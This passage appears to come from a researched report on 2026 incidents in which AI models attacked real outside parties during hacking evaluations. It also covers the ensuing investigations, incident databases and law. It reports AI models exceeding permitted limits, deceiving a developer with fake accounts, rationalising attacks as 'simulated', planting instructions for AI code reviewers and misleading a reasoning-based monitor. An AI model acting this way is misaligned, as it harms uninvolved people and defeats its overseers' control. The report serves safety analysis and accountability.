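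The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic is less worried about the January incident than about the other three because the model kept trying to stop, but it has not studied that incident as closely. A working exit would probably have ended the run before the model did any harm, so "operational failure" fits this incident better than it fits the PyPI attack. Even so, the model considered that it might be attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

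### Whether Mythos 5 believed in the simulation

The July verdict depended on Mythos 5 having sincerely believed that nothing around it was real. To test this, Anthropic checked whether the model could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

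This comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model had read the instruction that there was no internet access, which the copies had not, and it had some reason to trust its developer over appearances. But a sensible agent that starts from a false statement should doubt it more as contrary evidence builds up, and Mythos 5 did the opposite.

The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the model published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took this back and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop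 or scale back. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it would go ahead.

Anthropic warns that the model's answers changed with the wording of the question and with the audience. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described its reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the inconsistency shows that some of the answers can't have been honest reports of what the model believed.

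Resampling provided the most convincing evidence, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself. The researchers edited what Mythos 5 had seen so that the internet looked more obviously real, then restarted it just before it committed to the PyPI plan. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking because it thought the internet was simulated, this doubt should have led to fewer attacks.

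When the researchers inserted a statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it immediately in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent actions outweighed the instruction.

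The interpretability evidence is weaker. One tool turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description included some sign that the environment was real. But these descriptions can contain fabrications. The tool also sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, which may just be an accurate summary of the text the model was writing at the time. Anthropic treats these results as only suggestive, and its conclusion does not depend on them.

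Mythos 5 is a borderline case under the strict definition of misalignment. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so it may not have fully known that it was attacking real people. It does meet Shah and colleagues' broader definition, which includes absorbed biases. Criminal lawyers also use the term "recklessness" for suspecting a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which describes Mythos 5 well. It knew that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, had strong evidence that this was the real internet, and never systematically tried to find out.

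### How the other two models differed

Opus 4.7 never thought that its target was simulated. When the researchers asked it partway through the attack whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes in 89% of answers, but in 75% it said that it was authorised to be there. It had assumed that anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise was part of it.

In the resampling experiments, Opus 4.7 behaved as a model would if it falsely believed it had permission. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of continuations. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of those continuations involved only reading. An explicit note from the operator stopped it completely. Opus 4.7's conduct is therefore the closest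 of the three to a mistake, though a careless one, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The research model examined whether the internet was real more seriously than Mythos 5 did. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on the question and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. That gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, though Anthropic notes that the two comparisons cover different kinds of material. When challenged, the research model always conceded at least some bias. The researchers also changed its instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, and from the point where it lost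 its target, it did so every time.

In July, Anthropic's most encouraging evidence was that this model stopped by itself. When the researchers later restarted the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of continuations, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. The original outcome was probably lucky, and it no longer supports the hope that newer models respond better.

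### The newer models, and a decision in training

To test whether the problem had continued, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

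Anthropic advises caution with these rates. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do if they thought the victims were real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are in a test.

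Mythos 5 is also a very lenient standard. In the same exercise, Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs and another recent model, Sonnet 5, in 12%. Anthropic doubts that the exercise can rank its models precisely, but the results give little reason to think its newest models are its safest in this respect.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it did find a decision that probably made matters worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that such exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment,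 it took the model from midway through training and gave it more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Nobody at Anthropic wanted a model that would explain away evidence to keep attacking, so this was an alignment failure in the looser sense. It also resulted partly from a product decision. The July finding of misconfiguration had drawn attention to an open connection in another firm's test environment. The September finding of misalignment is less comfortable for Anthropic, because Anthropic alone trained the model and chose which version to release.

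### Why the first reading failed

In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said it believed. It explained that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It published them six days after finding them, which left very little time for resampling experiments.

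A Claude model that Anthropic uses to search transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness later made the same error. When the researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When they removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Companies increasingly rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch misconduct, but in this case including it made the monitor less effective. Based on a separate British test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even if the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

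Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer its first explanation. In July it published that explanation in a list of ways its incidents differed from those of OpenAI, one of its main competitors. Customers may also worry less about a badly configured test than about a misaligned model. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum essay, argues that a lab's commercial and reputational interests push it towards a hasty conclusion, and that the lab, though closest to the evidence, may therefore be the least able to judge it independently.

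But commercial interest isn't needed to explain the error, since the monitor had none and drew the same conclusion from the same text. Anthropic's researchers could also reasonably have started from a benign explanation, given the precedents in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. And the misconfiguration was real, so staff could confirm it within days and knew how to fix it, whereas they spent weeks on experiments to find out what Mythos 5 believed, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the answer.

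Anthropic also corrected itself in public within six weeks, which counts in its favour, though it had reasons not to wait. METR was going to read the transcripts, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute had reported misconduct by Mythos 5 in a test. Misconfiguration could not explain that misconduct, because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Commercial interest may still have affected how firmly Anthropic worded its July verdict. It could have reported the same facts without judging the models' motives.

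### What Anthropic still blames on the set-up

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it calls the configuration error the proximate cause. It is right that the error made the incidents possible. The mistake in the July verdict was to assume that the more the error explained, the less misalignment did.

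Some of the July findings about the models also remain unchanged. Each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it was doing. In those respects the incidents were milder than the one at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's remedies address both misconfiguration and misalignment. It has expanded its training on boundaries and now tests for these behaviours before release. It also asks outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed, check that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It recommends that testers write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet. The original prompts contained a false claim of this kind and no rule against going online, which gives the models a partial excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked.

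### How the press covered the two verdicts

Some of the July coverage blamed the models more than Anthropic did. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, wrote that the models had "managed to escape", although Anthropic had said that none of them deliberately tried to. He then discussed whether companies need stronger isolation, which was closer to Anthropic's emphasis. Forkast, a news site, repeated Anthropic's hopeful point about the research model.

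In September many reporters concentrated on the new incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* mentioned Mythos 5's recklessness but not that Anthropic had reversed its July judgement. Infosecurity Magazine also led with the fourth incident and left out the reversal. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted Anthropic on the misconfiguration. That is accurate about how the models got online, but it sounds much more like the July judgement than the September one. However, Gooding (2026), written for the security company Socket, gave the new explanation in its headline, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*.

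A fourth break-in is easier to fit into a headline than a new explanation of three earlier ones. People who had read in July that the tests were misconfigured could easily have read the September coverage without learning that Anthropic had changed its mind.

### METR's investigation

Nearly all of the evidence for the September verdict comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and could not check all of their work by hand. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read the worst case. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said the two organisations were discussing whether METR could have access to run the models involved.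 METR did not have that access for OpenAI's research model.

As of late November, METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents, although the first eight weeks had probably ended by then. Two other developments in October are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presented METR's assessment of the company's August risk report. The assessment used only that report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

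If METR can run Mythos 5, it could repeat the test on fresh copies and include the original instruction that there was no internet access. The case for biased reasoning would be much stronger if the copies still recognised most of the evidence as real. If they mostly called it simulated, Anthropic's false instruction would be more to blame than the company said in September.

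## The UK AI Security Institute's test, and the disclosures by Meta and Google

In late July 2026 Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. The testers had switched on internet access, so nobody could blame an accidental connection this time. AISI neither trained Mythos 5 nor sells it, so it had less reason than Anthropic to prefer an innocent explanation for the model's conduct. But it had designed the test, which was the obvious thing to blame other than the model.

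### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The institute tested seven models on hacking challenges in two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the share of the model's runs with such actions, about one in five, is a better measure of how often it went out of scope.

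The agent behind that sustained effort first tried permitted methods. When they failed, according to XenoSpectrum, it concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched there for a project to attack. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. It was still trying when the run reached its length limit. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

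One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done this on a far larger scale with their message board.

The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had started on 25 July, so agents had acted outside their operators' direction for up to three days without anyone noticing. This was a limited loss of control, even though staff regained control quickly once alerted.

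### What the institute said in August

The institute at once accepted part of the blame, writing that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no purpose-built monitoring of the test as it ran. The instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt ruled out the intended solution. The institute also described the agent's own part, which was to pursue its task persistently and deceive people without being told to.

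The institute said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Its analysis so far gave a "mixed picture". One reason, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, was that the model had reasoned that GitHub was real but treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

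Five days earlier, Anthropic had taken similar statements by Mythos 5 at face value and used them to judge its own incidents. The institute left the question open, and its later experiments justified that caution. In its first response to the British report, Anthropic still treated the incident mainly as a problem with testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

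### Telling the model that its target was real

On 23 October, the institute named alignment failures as a contributing cause in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. A model can fail by that definition without knowing that it has exceeded its limits, but the experiments behind the post, by Järviniemi and colleagues, produced a good deal of evidence about what Mythos 5 knew.

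Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the developer, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that it could harm nobody. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about its target.

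After the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, either by preparing further steps or by carrying them out. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Better evidence that the target was real did not reduce the attacks, as in Anthropic's resampling of the PyPI attack. This is strong evidence against an innocent mistake. It is weaker evidence that the model knew what it was doing at the time, because a direct question makes a model consider something it might otherwise never consider. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attack runs included reasoning about harm to real people. An agent that never considers whether its victim is real is reckless,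 but it may not meet the strict definition of misalignment. The institute suggests that alignment training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but it could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

When Mythos 5 did argue that the developer was simulated, its arguments were often bad, and the researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. In 90% of its answers about whether the developer was real, the model cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant as bait, though many ordinary developers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the developer could not be an outsider because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on one, which treats the rule the model was breaking as evidence that it was following the rule.

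Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", and it closely resembles the biased reasoning Anthropic had found in Mythos 5's attack during its own tests.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but three other Claude models and two OpenAI models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some models, the result depended on how the question was worded. When asked just whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly attacked people they had described as real.

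### Anthropic's October assessment

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In October it attributed the fault to the model's behaviour, whereas its August statement had emphasised how to test agents safely.

Dishonesty is in one respect easier to establish than an intention to hurt real people. An agent that invents several identities to support its own code has every reason to know that what it says is false, whoever is reading. How serious the dishonesty is depends again on what the agent believed about the reader. Lying to a fictional developer in a hacking exercise might be acceptable, and professional security testers sometimes deceive a client's staff with the client's permission. The replay matters to Anthropic's charge because it makes the lies much harder to defend as part of a game.

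Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at a password for the test computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI tools that might review its code. Anthropic judged the most serious case about as grave as the PyPI attack, but noted that the model had at least tried permitted methods first. In XenoSpectrum's account of the October assessments, recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

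Anthropic and the institute shared findings during their investigations, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Anthropic would also look better if the test was at fault, while the institute would look better if the model was. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### Whether the testers caused it

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* objected that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves, but that a tester can easily set them up to attack. The institute had turned off the developers' classifiers, given the models internet access, and asked them to hack without saying who was off limits.

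The point about disabled classifiers is the weakest part of this objection. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute disables them to see what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. The attack might well have failed with the classifiers on, but turning them off did not give Mythos 5 a reason to choose a stranger's project.

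The institute's larger experiment supports this, because it kept those conditions constant and changed the model. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with the classifiers off. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Their shared set-up can't account for differences that large.

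Some of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its rate may reflect inability more than unwillingness. Opus 5.5 never delivered one either, but recent Claude models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 32%, but in 89% of runs it said the results of its actions were fabricated, so it is hard to tell what it would do to real people.

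The complaint about unclear limits is much stronger. In the replay, a plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 additions about the facts had not stopped it in any. The institute had not given the agent an explicit rule at the start, and one would probably have prevented most of the harm it attempted. The institute explained that such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. That was a misjudgement about the test, but the expectation of the model was reasonable, because a human security tester doesn't need to be told to leave uninvolved people alone.

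Impossible tasks may also have contributed. Some of the misconfigured prompts barred the agent from the network it needed. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. The limit in those runs was clear but mistaken, and the model may have inferred that it was a mistake. It could still have reported the problem and stopped. UK AISI says that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior.

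The replay only partly answers the objection. It started when Mythos 5 had already chosen its victim and was about to act, so it tests whether the model would stop and gives much less evidence about why it began. The corrections also appeared in the agent's summary of its own work rather than in instructions from the testers, and a model might reasonably give a summary less weight. A better test would put the same facts and prohibition in the original instructions and run the agent from the beginning.

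None of this excuses the missing monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. By October the institute no longer allowed internet access by default in its hacking tests.

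### Meta blames its outside tester

Meta's incident became public on 5 August, the day after the institute's report. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company. One of them said it had also changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in and named a cause outside Meta. Its spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular built the tests in which Anthropic's models went astray.

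The developer blamed the tester, Irregular, which did not dispute this. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated.

That explains how Muse Spark reached the internet, but not why it attacked a real company once there. Anthropic's three models behaved quite differently from one another when they encountered the same kind of fault, and Muse Spark could have resembled any of them or none. To find out, Meta would need to run resampling experiments like Anthropic's.

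In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester put the responsibility back on the company (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The senator questioned Meta's internal safeguards, its containment of the model, its ability to detect unusual activity and its rules for approving tests with reduced guardrails. These are sensible questions for a company that hires a contractor to run dangerous tests, but they are all about Meta's controls. Good answers would not show whether Muse Spark understood that it was attacking a real business.

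### Google's three break-ins

Google made its admission in September. NBC News reported in its headline that the company's model had "gained unauthorized access to three outside systems". The Indian Express wrote that Google's model, Gemini, had hacked three companies in the "first known breakout by Google's AI". Both outlets presented the model as the actor, whereas Meta began its statement with a contractor's error.

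"Breakout" implies that the model got past its isolation, as OpenAI's agents did. "Gained unauthorized access" would also fit if somebody had left a connection open, as in the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic and Meta. The difference affects how much blame belongs to the test environment. Either way, Google would have to explain why its model entered somebody else's systems.

There is much less evidence about motive for the Meta and Google incidents than for the others. In their list of comparable cases, Järviniemi and colleagues cite detailed investigations of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reasoned. For Meta they cite only one company post, whose title describes the incident as "an issue involving a third-party cyber evaluation", and for Google only the NBC News article.

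## How incident databases, reporting laws and regulators record responsibility

Researchers and lawmakers who want to count or compare AI incidents rely mostly on databases and official reports. Most of the forms used to record these incidents have fields for the company that built the system and the people it harmed, but few have one for why the system acted as it did. The people filling them in usually know only what the press has reported.

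### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that collects press reports of harm involving AI. A standard sentence in its entries names the system's developer, its deployer and the parties it harmed. *Incident 1604* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face break-in, lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and, along with Hugging Face, a harmed party. It lists the models separately as "implicated" systems, together with the Hugging Face infrastructure they attacked.

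The form therefore assigns responsibility before anybody has studied the model. This is reasonable for a public record because editors can usually find out who ran a system but rarely what information it had. The entry links to OpenAI's later account of its "misaligned models", but a researcher who downloads the database and counts developers will miss that account.

Researchers have added further codes to some entries. One set, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, includes a field for the known technical failure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the set as a way to analyse why systems failed. This set comes closest to recording what went wrong inside a model, but news articles seldom contain the transcripts needed to determine that.

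The OECD's monitor also works from the news. In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated explanation attributes the attack to the system's "malfunction". That word suggests that something broke, but by OpenAI's August account, training had rewarded similar cheating, so the models were behaving much as they had learned to.

### Whose intent the categories describe

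Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the same database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm
- misuse, where only the user intends harm
- attacks on the AI system itself

The other three are unintentional:

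- AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and biased output
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where somebody has deployed it

In this scheme, intent always belongs to a developer, a user or an attacker. A facial recognition error that leads to a wrongful arrest counts as an AI failure. So, presumably, would a case where an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes it. The scheme cannot distinguish a mistake from misalignment.

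It also requires judgements about companies that outsiders can rarely make. Adam Raine's death would count as integration harm if ChatGPT was working as designed when it talked to him, as his parents allege, but as an AI failure if long conversations had weakened its safety training. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a matter of degree and that many cases involve negligence or reckless disregard. Judging them would require knowing how the company made its decisions. Hoffmann therefore treats the harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is fair but favours companies that disclose little.

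In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but there was too little public information about the AI system to tell which. Some incidents had more than one mechanism.

The MIT AI Risk Repository applies a different scheme to the whole database, with separate fields for the entity that caused the harm (human, AI or other), for intent, and for whether the harm came before or after deployment. A coder could use these fields to record that an AI had caused harm intentionally, but the codes are assigned by a language model from the reports in the database. According to the repository, this tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a good result for summarising the reports, but it is not evidence about the motives of the AI systems in the incidents.

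About half of the incidents in the MIT data are intentional, whereas Hoffmann concluded that most were unintentional. Hoffmann's rule for borderline cases may explain part of the gap, and the two projects covered different entries. Deepfakes probably contribute to the gap too, since making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems in the MIT data. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans rather than AI.

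The database depends on journalists, who favour striking stories, and on the few people who submit most of the reports, so this trend does not show that AI systems themselves are becoming less of a problem. For example, many of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo because Atherton, who edits the database, had decided to search the local press there (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the entries, and "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse" for 11. That last group includes both the Hugging Face break-in, which no person directed, and an extortionist's use of AI against a cloud account.

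Incidents during testing are especially easy to miss. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT data happened before deployment, and the public generally learns about a company's internal tests only if the company or a victim discloses them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that other developers could have had such incidents without disclosing them.

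### What happens when the responsible party is known

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied what followed 962 incidents in the database and concluded that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. A single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a recorded response. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of all the incidents and in 29% of those with a response.

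These figures are weak evidence about whether naming a company makes it more or less likely to answer for the harm. The database's editors meant to record official statements from developers and deployers, but 97% of the reports they tagged did not meet that definition. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, the editors tagged 21 reports as responses, covering parents, the school, the police and others. People also have more reason to turn to legislators when there is no company to complain to, which can skew the comparison.

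The evidence on the quality of companies' answers is more persuasive. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a company volunteered, and none explained what the company had learned or would change. Other companies shifted the blame when journalists asked. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage was similar. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August and September 2026 were unusually informative, although no law required them.

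### What California and New York require

California's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four things:

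- tampering with a model's weights, or gaining unauthorised access to them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

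The law does not define loss of control. Under any reading of the phrase, an agent could attack other companies for weeks without meeting that part of the definition if it injured nobody. The law's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. This describes the Hugging Face incident well, but the law requires an enormous amount of harm.

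Deception is the only one of the four that requires no actual harm, and the only one that depends on what the model was trying to do, because someone has to judge whether it used deception to subvert its developer's controls. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has most of the evidence and an obvious interest in the answer.

The state's incident report form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require a field for the cause.

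New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill text published by the New York State Senate uses the same four definitions and requires the same four items in a report, but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could use that clause to blame a malicious user, a contractor or a misconfigured test.

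### Whether the 2026 incidents qualified

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The definition of deception is harder to apply. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The falsified entries that METR later found in some transcripts could count as deception that occurred outside a test for deception. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could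 reasonably dispute that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow was probably right, but he answered 16 days before METR published its evidence.

Mythos 5's lies in the British test seem even further outside the definition, because the model lied to an outside software developer and the law covers only deception against the company that made the model. In Anthropic's own tests, the models injured nobody and did not try to hide what they were doing. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of that summer's disclosures triggered the law. People died in the chatbot cases, but few would describe those deaths as the result of a loss of control.

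No SB 53 report about any of these incidents is publicly known. A developer could have filed one without the public knowing, since the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will begin publishing anonymised, combined summaries of them in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

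State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to strengthen SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack.

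### Consumer protection and the kill switch

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

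The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is investigating companies' conduct. If a company promised safeguards it did not have, the promise was misleading whether its model attacked somebody by mistake or knowingly. The documents could still reveal a good deal about the models, and a company's public explanation of an incident could become evidence. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a sincere but mistaken attribution, such as Anthropic's in July.

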